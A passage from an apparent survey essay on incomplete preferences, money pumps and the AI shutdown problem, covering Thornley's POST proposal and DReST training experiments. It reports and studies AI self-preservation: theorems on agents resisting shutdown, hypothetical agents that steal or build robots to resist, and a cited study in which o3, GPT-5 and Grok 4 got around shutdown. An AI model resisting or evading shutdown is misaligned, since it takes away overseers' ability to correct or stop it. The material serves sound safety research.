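Thornley proposes that agents with gaps follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have turned down. After swapping A for D, the council would refuse E. With the four offers, it would refuse H at the end because it had turned down D, so refusing the third offer would safely leave it with A. It would refuse E because it prefers A, and F because it had turned down E. It would end up with A or D.

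The policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its later choices. The agent would give up x for a later choice between y and z only if at least one of them was no worse than x. The policy could then conflict with the agent's preferences only if the agent preferred y to z but the policy ruled out y for being worse than x. In that case, z would also be worse than x by transitivity, so the agent would not have given up x.

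Gustafsson considers a similar policy of following an adopted plan unless one prefers to depart from it. If rationality required this policy, the argument for completeness would fail, but Gustafsson sees no reason why rationality would require it. When the contractor makes the fourth offer, the council's only objection to H is that it could have had D. D is no longer available, so choosing H over A at that point would not be irrational.

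That may be right about the fourth offer alone, but it is a weak reason to accept E at the start. A council that can count on itself to keep A does not need to protect itself against H. Gustafsson's rule of precaution applies even to an agent that is certain it will make the safe choice later, which is hard to accept. The designer of an AI system can build the policy in, so whether the system departs from it matters more than whether departing would be irrational.

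*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises a related objection to the standard pump for circular preferences, in which the agent acts as if each choice were its last. Gustafsson's four offers depend instead on the claim that options the council has already lost should not affect what it does next. They don't require shortsightedness, since the council foresees all of them.

### When staying put loses something

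Bewley's inertia rule blocks the two-swap pump at the first step, because the council holds A and does not prefer D to it. If each offer comes as a surprise, every plan the council accepts is better than the one it held, so a series of swaps can't leave it with a worse plan than it started with.

But the same rule can make an agent miss a gain. Suppose the council starts with E, and the contractor will offer D first and then offer A in exchange for D. A shortsighted council refuses D because D is no better than E, so it is never offered A. Nobody has exploited the council, but it again has E when it could have had A.

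An agent that foresees both offers can treat D as a step towards A. Bewley relies on planning to handle such cases. Individual choices in a foreseen series may look circular, but an agent can't fall into a money pump if it follows a plan that no other plan beats.

### Choosing among whole plans

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns this idea into a rule called *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. Before each choice, the agent takes three steps.

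1. It lists the plans still open to it. A plan specifies what to do at every later choice, whatever happens in between.
2. It drops any plan if it prefers another one on the list. It then drops any plan that it considers exactly as good as a dropped one, and repeats this until nothing more goes.
3. If several plans remain, it avoids those that were already worse than a plan available earlier.

The second step comes from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015), which illustrates it with a teacher ranking three students. Ann is clearly better than Bob at maths and about as good at English, so she ranks above him. Bob and Carol rank equally because each is clearly better at one subject. Ann and Carol have overlapping scores in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked. The usual test for a maximal option would allow the teacher to choose Ann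 or Carol. Bradley's test rules out Carol because she is only as good as Bob, who is worse than Ann. When preferences are transitive, as they are in the town, both tests give the same result.

In the two-swap pump, the council's possible plans end with A, D or E, and it drops the one that ends with E. If it then swaps A for D, both D and E pass the second step when the next offer arrives, but the third step rules out E because E is worse than A. If the council instead starts with E, it drops the plan of keeping E, so it must accept D and may then keep D or go on to A.

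Petersen proves results for two kinds of agent. A *naive* agent picks a plan as if it were sure to carry it out, and may reconsider at each step. A *sophisticated* agent works backwards from the last choice and considers only plans it would be willing to carry out when the time came.

| Agent | No chance events | With chance events |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Follows only plans that passed the second step at the start | The same, if an event's probability doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it |
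| Sophisticated | Reaches only outcomes that passed the second step at the start | Follows only plans that passed among those it could carry out, without that condition |

The condition for the naive agent fails if, for example, a funding body predicts how the council would spend a grant before deciding whether to award it. Naive agents with complete preferences have the same limitation.

The sophisticated agent's result depends on the third step. Petersen shows that Bradley's test alone is not enough, because working backwards compares only the options left at each point. If D and E are the only options, both are acceptable, but adding A makes E unacceptable and leaves D acceptable.

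These proofs assume that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout and never form a cycle that contains a strict preference. The proofs with chance events also assume exact probabilities. Petersen excludes agents that use a range of probabilities, so the results don't directly cover Bewley's kind of gap.

Planning also helps the town that gives up a plan at (5.4, 5.4) for a coin toss between A and D, then loses by swapping the result for C. Listing each plan in full shows where the loss comes from.

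| Plan | Average time saved | Average quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Don't toss | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Toss and keep the result | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Toss, and swap only A for C | 3.5 | 7 |
| Toss, and swap only D for C | 7 | 3.5 |
| Toss, and swap either for C | 5 | 5 |

Tossing and keeping the result is better than not tossing, and better than swapping the result for C whether it is A or D. This rules out those two plans and leaves the other three acceptable. Swapping only A is acceptable, and so is swapping only D, so an agent that forgot its plan after the toss could end up willing to swap in both cases, which is in effect a plan it ruled out. It therefore seems safest for a system to record the plan it adopted as well as the options it refused.

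### A contract that fills the gap

An agent may have to behave as if it had a complete ranking to avoid these losses. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that agents with gaps in their rankings have a reason to fill them. Wentworth had earlier argued that an agent could have gaps without losing anything, but he changed his mind after a discussion with Nate Soares.

In their example, two people, John and David, share a pizza. They represent two parts of a single agent, which prefers one topping to another only if both of them do.

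| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David get three chances to exchange their pizza for a randomly chosen one, and either can veto an exchange. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and the offer is anchovy, John vetoes it, and if they have anchovy and the offer is pepperoni, David vetoes it. They are in the same position as the council when it refused D and so never reached A.

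Before any offers arrive, John and David can sign a contract. John agrees to let them trade mushroom for anchovy, and David agrees to let them trade anchovy for pepperoni. This gives them a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. The contract could be a bad deal for one of them if one kind of trade comes up much more often than the other. Wentworth and Lorell therefore have each promise take effect at random, with probabilities that keep the expected amount of anchovy unchanged.

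Suppose they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. John's promise always takes effect, and David's does with probability 7/9. The chance of ending with mushroom falls from 10.4 to 5.6 per cent, and the chance of ending with pepperoni rises from 23.2 to 28 per cent. The chances of the other toppings don't change. Both people gain 0.048 on average.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that this works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a third that it can't rank against either. For the town, A, E and D are such a trio. When there is no such trio, a single utility function can represent the agent's preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such a trio has an incentive to fill in the missing preferences, possibly at random, until a utility function describes what it does.

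They present this as a sketch and point out several weaknesses. John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade, which could make sense if a designer or a training process sets a shortsighted agent's preferences in advance. New information during trading could make the promises unattractive, so the contract might need to be a flexible policy. If John and David expect different offers, there may be no probabilities that both accept.

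Petersen traces the gain to John and David's rule of keeping what they have unless the next offer is better. An agent that compares whole plans doesn't need a contract. If it has mushroom and knows that anchovy and then pepperoni are coming, it won't plan to stay with mushroom. So the loss in the example seems to come from keeping what they have without looking ahead, rather than from the gaps themselves. The example also gives some support to Gustafsson's point that if an agent has to revise its preferences to avoid exploitation, that counts against the original preferences. Petersen's rule, though, leaves the preferences as they are.

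### What an agent may do and what it does

Wentworth objects to this reply in the discussion of Petersen's essay. He argues that the rule only moves the problem to the start, because the agent somehow picks one of the acceptable plans and from then on acts as if it had a complete ranking that favours that plan.

Petersen's answer uses Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require, and the choice the agent makes. Petersen imagines a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water and sets off towards one of them. Once it is walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone the other way and may do so next time. If we gave the mule a complete ranking with hay and water tied, we would wrongly predict that it would always choose the hay if the bale were slightly larger.

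The disagreement is easier to see when the results of several choices add up. Suppose the town has two districts and must choose A or D+ for the first and A+ or D for the second. The plus sign again means 0.1 more on each score.

| First district | Second district | Total time saved | Total quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | 18.1 | 4.1 |
| A | D | 11 | 11 |
| D+ | A+ | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| D+ | D | 4.1 | 18.1 |

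Building A and then D is worse on both counts than building D+ and then A+. If the council builds A in the first district, it therefore has to build A+ in the second, even though it can't rank A+ against D. Someone who saw only the second choice might think the council preferred A+. If the council builds D+ first, it can still choose either plan for the second district.

This pressure grows with the number of districts. If the council gave up a lot of quiet for a little time in one district but refused a much better rate in another, reversing both choices could leave the town with more quiet and more time. A council that avoided such mistakes across hundreds of districts would act in nearly all of them as if it had a fixed w, though its preferences would still not determine which w.

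Both sides therefore seem partly right. Petersen cares about what the agent would accept at the start. Before the series begins, the council is free to follow any of several plans, and no complete ranking describes everything it is free to do. Wentworth cares about what the agent will do once it is running, and partway through the series a complete ranking might predict the council's remaining choices very well. The difference matters because one proposal for keeping AI systems willing to shut down depends on gaps that last.

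### Offers that nobody foresaw

Petersen's reply assumes that the agent considered every possibility when it chose its plan. For offers the agent never imagined, Petersen uses a version of the rule that forbids choosing anything worse than an option the agent knew it could have had.

Some losses are then unavoidable. The council might build A and learn only afterwards that choosing D would have led to an offer of something better than both. The gap in the council's ranking does not cause this loss, because a council with a complete ranking that treated A and D as equally good could suffer it too.

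An unexpected offer can also make an agent act as if it ranked two options that it has left unranked. Suppose the council swaps A for D without knowing that an offer of E will follow. The council has not ranked D against E, but E is worse than A, which the council gave up, so it has to keep D. It acts as if it preferred D to E, although it would have been free to choose either if it had never held A.

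Petersen proves limits on how much a surprise can restrict the agent's choice, assuming transitive preferences and no chance events. If the surprise reveals only new routes to outcomes the agent already knew it could reach, the agent can choose among the acceptable outcomes as freely as before. If the surprise reveals new outcomes, the agent can still choose freely among options that it can't rank against one another and that are not worse than any other option.

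Another result quantifies this. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can rank any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. The agent then always keeps a free choice among at least as many options as there are groups. The town's five plans form three groups: A with E, B with C, and D alone. The council therefore keeps a free choice among A, B and D however the offers arrive, as long as all three are available.

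Options often don't fall into such groups. The town's groups break down if building nothing is also an option, because every plan beats it, and that would put all the plans in one group. The previous result still covers the choice among A, B and D. Neither result covers a gap such as the one between D and E, where one of the options is worse than something else. Petersen leaves open what happens when surprises and chance events occur together.

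### Memory, foresight and changing preferences

The arguments differ in what they require of the agent.

| Argument | What the agent uses from the past | What it foresees | Its preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bewley: inertia with surprise offers | Its current position | None of the new offers | Fixed |
| Gustafsson: four offers | Nothing | Every offer | Fixed |
| Thornley: refusing to settle for less | Options it turned down | Every offer | Fixed, with transitive strict preferences |
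| Petersen: foreseen choices | Plans available earlier | Every possible offer, with exact probabilities for chance events | Fixed, with no cycle containing a strict preference |
| Petersen: unforeseen offers | Options it knew about earlier | Only part of the series | Fixed and transitive |
| Wentworth and Lorell: contract | The contract | Likely offers before trading, nothing during it | Filled in before trading |

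If an AI system works in separate sessions, one session may swap A for D, and the next, with no record of A, may accept E, even though E is worse than A. The system can prevent this by keeping a list of rejected options across sessions. The list can be short. If A is on it, the system doesn't need to list anything worse than A, because any option worse than one of those is also worse than A.

Fixed preferences are a stronger assumption, because an assistant keeps learning what people want. Suppose the council swaps A for D and then decides that w is 0.9. D is now worth 2.7 and E is worth 7.3. Thornley's policy, read literally, would require the council to refuse E, because E is worse than A, which the council turned down. But A is no longer available, and E is much better than D. The system should therefore first compare the remaining options using the council's current preferences, and use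 its list of rejected options only to choose among those that this comparison doesn't rule out. Petersen's rule already follows this order.

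## Leaving a comparison open on purpose: the case of shutdown

An unresolved comparison that could change an AI's choice is usually a reason to ask someone for an answer. Some AI safety researchers instead want to build agents that leave one comparison permanently unresolved, because they expect an agent that has ranked every outcome to interfere when people try to switch it off.

### The shutdown problem

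Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) addresses a problem that Nate Soares and colleagues posed in 2015. The task is to design an agent that shuts down when people press its shutdown button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This is hard only when the agent knows about the button and can interfere with it, for instance by disabling it or copying itself to another server.

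Suppose the council puts an AI agent in charge of resurfacing streets and may shut it down after one month or two. The length of a run, or trajectory, is the time until shutdown. If the agent leaves the shutdown button alone, there is a 50 per cent chance that the council will press it after a month. The agent could lower that chance to 20 per cent or raise it to 90. Thornley's first theorem is that an agent that prefers to stay on will try to prevent the council from pressing the button, and one that prefers to be off will try to get it pressed, because doing so makes the outcome it prefers more likely. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent plans by working backwards from later choices and doesn't mind tampering with the button in itself.

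An agent with no preference about the button would have no such motive, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. For example, an agent that wants to resurface as many streets as possible prefers a two-month run that finishes 10 streets to one that finishes 9. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it can't be indifferent between each of those runs and a one-month run that finishes 5, because it would then have to be indifferent between 9 streets and 10. So it must have a preference about when it shuts down in at least one of those two comparisons with the shorter run. According to the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later.

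This reasoning fails if the agent's preferences are incomplete, because the agent can then prefer 10 streets to 9 and still have no preference between the short run and either long one.

### Why exact indifference is fragile

If a designer instead used a bonus for early shutdown to make 5 streets in one month exactly as good as 9 in two, a small change in either total would break the tie. The agent would prefer to stay on if dry weather raised the two-month total to 10, and would prefer that the council press the button if a lorry broke down and the total fell to 8. With a gap, neither change would give the agent a preference.

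Stuart Armstrong proposed a bonus that varies with the agent's prospects, so that the tie between shutting down and continuing always holds. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, objects that such an agent acts as if it were certain that nobody will shut it down. It has no reason to keep its shutdown button working, and it will start long projects it is very unlikely to finish.

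### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley proposes training agents to have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths. The street agent would prefer 10 streets to 9 over two months, but would not rank a two-month run against a one-month run, whatever the street totals.

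Thornley argues that this agent would not decide at random whether to resist shutdown, because a competent agent never faces a plain choice between running for one length of time and running for another. Whatever it does, shutdown might come early or late, and its actions only change the odds. A competent agent would not give any length a probability of exactly zero, because it could then never revise that belief, however strong the evidence.

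The proposal therefore needs a principle for actions that change the odds. Thornley illustrates it with an ice cream shop where a wheel picks your flavour. If you have no preference among the flavours, you won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. In general, an agent with no preference among several outcomes won't give anything up to make some of them more likely. Applied to POST, this principle gives a condition called *Neutrality*. If two options have the same possible lengths, and one is at least as good at every length and better at some, the agent chooses that one, regardless of how likely each length is.

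Thornley's example is a misaligned agent that cares only about making paperclips.

| | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

Resisting shutdown means making one fewer paperclip, whether shutdown comes early or late, but it makes a late shutdown much more likely. An agent that maximises expected paperclips therefore resists. A neutral agent compares its options separately for each shutdown time, 1 paperclip against 0 if early and 3 against 2 if late, so it allows shutdown. Thornley expects the same result in almost every situation, since resistance nearly always uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal.

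Neutrality leaves some choices open. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 at the next step if it is still running. Taking the dollar is better if shutdown comes early, and investing is better if it comes late. With further assumptions, Thornley derives a stronger rule, *Neutrality+*, under which the agent maximises

Σ_l u_l(X_l),

where X_l is what option X yields if the run has length l, and u_l is the utility function for runs of that length. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1, or 2, and investing scores 0 + 3, so the agent invests. (Designers can train the agent to give some lengths more weight than others.) An ordinary maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length under option X. Without that factor, the agent acts as if it could not affect when shutdown comes, even if it knows that it can.

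This rule ranks any two options that have the same finite set of possible lengths. If Thornley is right that a deployed agent faces only choices between such options, the agent completely ranks the options available to it, even though it leaves many possible outcomes unranked.

The argument also depends on some disputed principles. Thornley uses Negative Dominance, which Francis and Gustafsson reject, to show that an agent with POST has no preference between gambles that share no lengths. He suggests that developers could train this lack of preference directly, which would make the proof less important. Neutral agents also violate Independence, the condition that Lederman was inclined to give up.

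### Cases where the agent might still resist

An agent could prevent shutdown by accident, for example by building its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button. Thornley proposes providing several independent ways to shut it down.

A harder case arises when surviving after resisting would be evidence that the agent is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips at the second step. Resisting then yields 0 paperclips if shutdown comes early and 10 if it comes late, while allowing shutdown yields 1 and 3. Neutrality doesn't decide between these, and Neutrality+ with equal weights favours resisting, by a total of 10 to 4. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly trying would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would make only a token effort. In Thornley's example, that effort raises the chance of a late shutdown from 10 per cent to 10.01 per cent. This reply is reassuring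 only if a token effort is unlikely to work.

Agents may also try to "manage the news". Suppose a coin toss will decide whether an agent's third step can earn $3 or nothing, and people will probably shut the agent down before that step if the toss goes well. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf only if the toss goes well. A larger share of the runs that reach the third step will then be lucky, so the expected total for those runs rises from $2.50 to $3.33. The total for runs that end sooner stays at $2. A neutral agent would therefore build the robot if it were free. If the robot cost $1, then under Neutrality+ with equal weights, building it would score 3.33 and not building it would score 4.50, so the agent would decline. It would build the robot at any price below about 42 cents. Thornley argues that people can make such arrangements expensive,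 and that the cheapest ones will usually be easy to notice.

### Training by varied choice

Developers can't simply write POST into a neural network, so they need a reward that produces it. Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, introduced one called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*, or DReST, and tested it on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. The agent does the same task many times in a row and earns less for a length it has already chosen often. The reward on run i is

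λ^(n − (i−1)/k) · c/m,

where c is the agent's score, m is the best score possible at the chosen length, n is how often the agent has already chosen that length, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m removes the advantage of long runs that offer higher scores. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent chose the long run both times before. On the third run, the reward is multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses the long run again and by 1.11 if it chooses the short one. The runs look identical to the agent, so it can't just take turns. It does best by choosing the length at random and then working as well as it can.

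*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. In the grid experiments, agents could press a button that delayed shutdown. On unfamiliar grids, agents with an ordinary reward always ran for the same length of time before shutdown on a given grid, while agents with DReST varied it. The DReST agents also collected 74 per cent of the coin value available at the length they chose, compared with 64 to 67 per cent for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so choosing lengths at random may have helped to prevent overfitting.

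In October 2026 the team found that the order of the options had partly caused its first results with language models. It reran the tests with larger models, random option orders and brief reasoning before each answer. A typical question in the updated *Towards Shutdownable Agents* offers a choice between shutdown after 60,000 steps, with a legal summary scoring 3 or 1, and shutdown after 100,000 steps, with a summary scoring 6 or 4. The model should vary the number of steps before shutdown but always deliver the better summary available at that length. The table shows how much the models varied the length, measured by entropy, and what share of the best available score they achieved at the length they chose.

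| Model | Variation after ordinary training | Variation after DReST | Share of best score after DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 99.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 | 0.76 | 99.8% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 | 0.65 | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 | 0.88 | 99.3% |

Variation can be at most 1, but the team estimated it from eight answers to each question, and a fair coin flipped eight times would average only about 0.90. The best of the four models therefore split its answers almost evenly.

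A further test measured whether the models would accept a lower score to influence when they were shut down, a choice they had not been trained on. In one question, a model could write a script that raised the chance of a late shutdown from 35 to 75 per cent but took two points off its score whether shutdown came early or late. The script still raised the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an ordinary maximiser should write it and a neutral model should not. Compared with ordinary training, DReST reduced the share of answers that accepted such trades by 5 to 20 percentage points, and by 17 to 27 when the expected gain was small. The training clearly carries over to some extent, but the models still sometimes made the trade, which a neutral agent would never do.

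### A gap or mere randomness

The varied answers seem to show a gap. The models almost always avoided the weaker piece of work, so they were not answering indiscriminately. A tie also seems unlikely, because the better long option in the published examples scores three or four points more than the better short one, and an agent that was indifferent at one such difference should have a preference at another. The small-improvement test would be a stricter check.

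The results on whether models accept a lower score to influence shutdown are harder to interpret, because a model that usually does so will do so less often if its answers simply become more random. The earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* included controls for this. A Qwen model tended to influence shutdown when that improved its score at each length, was nearly evenly split when it did not affect the score, and leaned against it when it lowered the score. A Llama model was reluctant even when influencing shutdown would have improved its score at each length, so it seemed to have learned to avoid the action rather than to be neutral. The October tests replaced these results, but similar controls would still help distinguish neutrality from randomness or avoidance.

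Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent that reliably chooses at random has no preference, whatever happens inside it. The remaining question is then whether the agent would still choose at random in unfamiliar situations with much more at stake. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that instilling POST robustly might be as hard as aligning the agent with human preferences, which would defeat its purpose as a failsafe. They expect it to be easier because POST is a simple condition and developers can easily observe which length an agent chose, but they haven't yet tested this.

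### What neutrality costs

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that POST makes agents much less useful. Suppose a run on a grid lasts two steps, but pressing a button adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect both coins on the grid. An agent with POST presses it only half the time, and would do the same if the extra steps offered a thousand coins. The experiments' measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss, because it compares the agent only with others that chose the same run length.

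Thorstad compares such an agent to someone who reasons that they will have more money if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. They overlook that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley replies to a similar objection that this reasoning fails only for people who would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. A neutral agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so it isn't miscalculating. This reply defends the agent's consistency, but its user may still care a great deal about whether the run is long or short.

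One of Thornley's own examples shows how large the loss can be. An agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next step. Its chance of continuing is 99 per cent if it works honestly and 1 per cent if it steals. The expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing, but a neutral agent steals because stealing yields a dollar more whether or not it keeps running. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law. This works for mistakes that people notice and can undo, but less well if the agent's reckless act does permanent damage.

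People can avoid some of the loss in Thorstad's example if they control how long the agent runs. If the council wants another month of resurfacing, it can leave the street agent on. The agent doesn't need to want the extra month to do good work during it.

### Whether agents would resist in the first place

Thorstad also questions whether the first theorem shows much about real emergencies, since nobody in its setting has asked the agent to shut down. A request can change the agent's beliefs, by suggesting that continuing would be harmful, and it can also change the agent's preferences. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but would rather drop it than disobey. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes may object to tampering with the button after a request, which contradicts one of the theorem's assumptions.

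This seems right about agents that care enough and understand the request. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes agents that share a rational human's payoffs and may still avoid shutdown because neither side sees everything the other sees. POST is also meant for cases where training has failed to make an agent care. Thorstad replies that failing to do everything we want is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

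Experiments don't settle the matter. Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned thirteen models, partway through a set of maths problems, that continuing would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. Much of the behaviour may have come from confusion about the instructions, and no harm depended on whether the models shut down.

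### Putting obedience first

Benavoli and colleagues argue that safe AI needs incomplete preferences, but they solve the shutdown problem in another way. They argue for incomplete preferences because forced choices make people look irrational to an AI assistant that is learning what they want. Their model of this learning is a signalling game in which the person, who knows the goal, sends preferences as messages, and the assistant then acts or defers. They give the assistant and the person the same goal, and in the versions they study, the person has no incentive to lie.

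Benavoli and colleagues first assume that an agent's preferences about the shutdown instruction and about its task are independent, so that the two values add up. If switching off is worth 5, an agent whose remaining work is worth 3 will switch off unasked, and one whose work is worth 8 will refuse a request to switch off. The value of switching off therefore has to depend on whether someone has asked for it. Even then, valuable enough work could outweigh any finite value. They propose a *lexicographic* ranking, in which the agent first compares options by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only to break ties.

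This ranking can be complete, so it settles the comparison that Thornley leaves open. It also avoids the random choice of length that Thorstad criticises. But Benavoli and colleagues concede that preferences which depend on the instruction in this way are hard to learn from data. Strict priority also seems awkward when outcomes are uncertain. An agent that applies it to probabilities will give up any amount of useful work to reduce its chance of disobeying even slightly.

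### When an answer does harm

Under Thornley's proposal, a truthful answer from the council could make the agent less safe. Suppose the council tells the street agent that 9 streets in two months are better than 5 in one month. If the agent adopts this preference, it gains a reason to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button after a month. The council itself may have a settled preference, since it probably wants the longer run unless something goes wrong. But leaving the comparison open in the agent's preferences lets the council decide when to stop.

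Other people could close the gap by accident. A developer who fits one reward to forced choices between long and short runs would give the agent a ranking of lengths. A contract like John and David's would do the same. The agent might also close the gap itself, because money pumps that exploit violations of Independence could give it a reason to rewrite its preferences. Thornley expects such rewriting to be difficult, resource-intensive and usually easy to notice. Developers would still need to record which gaps are deliberate, so that a system designed to ask useful questions doesn't treat them as missing data.

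## Testing which comparisons a trained model has settled

Developers who want a model to settle one comparison and leave another open need a way to check whether training did this. Most tests show a language model two outcomes and make it pick one, even if it has not ranked them.

### Decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models, asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They repeated each question, usually ten times, and swapped the order of the options.

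They then fitted a score to each outcome, letting it vary from one answer to the next along a bell curve. If outcome x has an average score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), the chance that the model chooses x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve up to that point. These scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cycles. The rate fell below 1 per cent of triples for the largest models, compared with the 25 per cent that coin tosses would produce.

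Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by decisiveness, meaning how consistently a model picked the same outcome when a comparison was repeated. Larger models were more decisive, which they read as a sign of emerging completeness. But an agent can have either property without the other. An agent that considers all outcomes equally good has complete preferences and no decisiveness. A council with a gap between A and D might habitually build the faster plan whenever it has to choose, which would make it look perfectly decisive.

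The same difficulty affects how Mazeika and colleagues interpret indecision. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It took the money when the sum rose to $10,000 and the car when the sum fell to $1,000. They conclude that GPT-4o uses "always pick A" to express indifference. As evidence, they show that averaging over both orders, which turns such answers into an even split, makes the fitted scores more accurate. But averaging would also improve the fit if the answers reflected a gap, because a single score can't distinguish a gap from a tie. Changes of $2,000 and $7,000 are too large for a small-improvement test. Offering $3,010 would be a better test, since a model that was indifferent at $3,000 should then take the money in either order.

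### Allowing other answers

According to scores fitted to its forced choices, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared countries again using two rating scales. GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but consistently valued them equally on a five-point scale that included one. Equal value may be its settled view, or it may be a safe answer that training favours whenever it is available.

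*Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". On questions about their stated preferences, models gave one of these answers between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time. "Equal Preference" suggests a tie, while "Depends" could indicate a gap or a lack of information. The analysis excludes both answers because rankings are hard to build from them. That makes sense for comparing rankings, but it discards the evidence needed to find gaps.

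Some models don't answer "can't decide" even when that is correct. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a record of someone's preferences that left certain pairs undetermined. The models almost never gave that answer, and rewriting the record in ordinary language did not help. This tests how well a model reads another agent's preferences, not whether it has unsettled comparisons of its own, but an adviser to a town council needs that skill too.

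### A firm choice between identical options

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) propose a completeness index for economic choices. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, given the expected return and risk of each, and to reply with a single letter. The index is the probability that the reply is one of the letters on offer. If the options are A and B, a model that gives "A" a probability of 70 per cent and "B" 28 per cent scores 0.98.

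Eight of the twelve models scored above 0.99, but this shows only that they kept to the answer format, not that they had ranked the portfolios. A model would score 1 if it replied "A" to every question, and would lose points if it began to write "neither".

A second index shows that a firm answer need not reflect a preference, because a model can be almost perfectly decisive between identical options. Buchanan and Foster offered each portfolio against an exact copy of itself and scored the models from 0, for always choosing the same letter, to 1, for an even split. GPT-4o scored 0.998 for completeness but 0.009 on this test, so on average it chose one letter about 99.5 per cent of the time. Gemma 4 31B scored 1.000 and 0.000. Buchanan and Foster note that this bias costs an investor nothing, since the portfolios are the same.

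After correcting for position, Buchanan and Foster found that every model still favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. When two comparisons implied a third, the model's choice in the third agreed with them in 86 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The strength of a preference was less stable. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others often changed the odds of a model choosing one of those two over the other.

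### One noisy ranking or several

Errors can make a model with a complete ranking look inconsistent. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether errors alone could explain the inconsistency. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of items within each of four 50-item lists. Two lists called for judgments about which joke was funnier and which person to sacrifice to a runaway car. The other two, on city populations and isotope half-lives, had correct answers. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

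If a model applies one ranking with random errors, its choices should show *strong stochastic transitivity*. When x beats y at least half the time, and y beats z at least half the time, x should beat z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. GPT-OSS 20B violated this rule by choosing in a cycle. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the violations were larger than random error would produce, and they remained when Chawla and colleagues examined each wording and order separately.

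Switching between rankings can cause such violations. Suppose a model compares the town's plans at w = 0.2 half the time and at w = 0.8 the other half. It always chooses A over E, but it chooses each of them over B only half the time. If the model had one noisy ranking, it would have to choose A over B every time.

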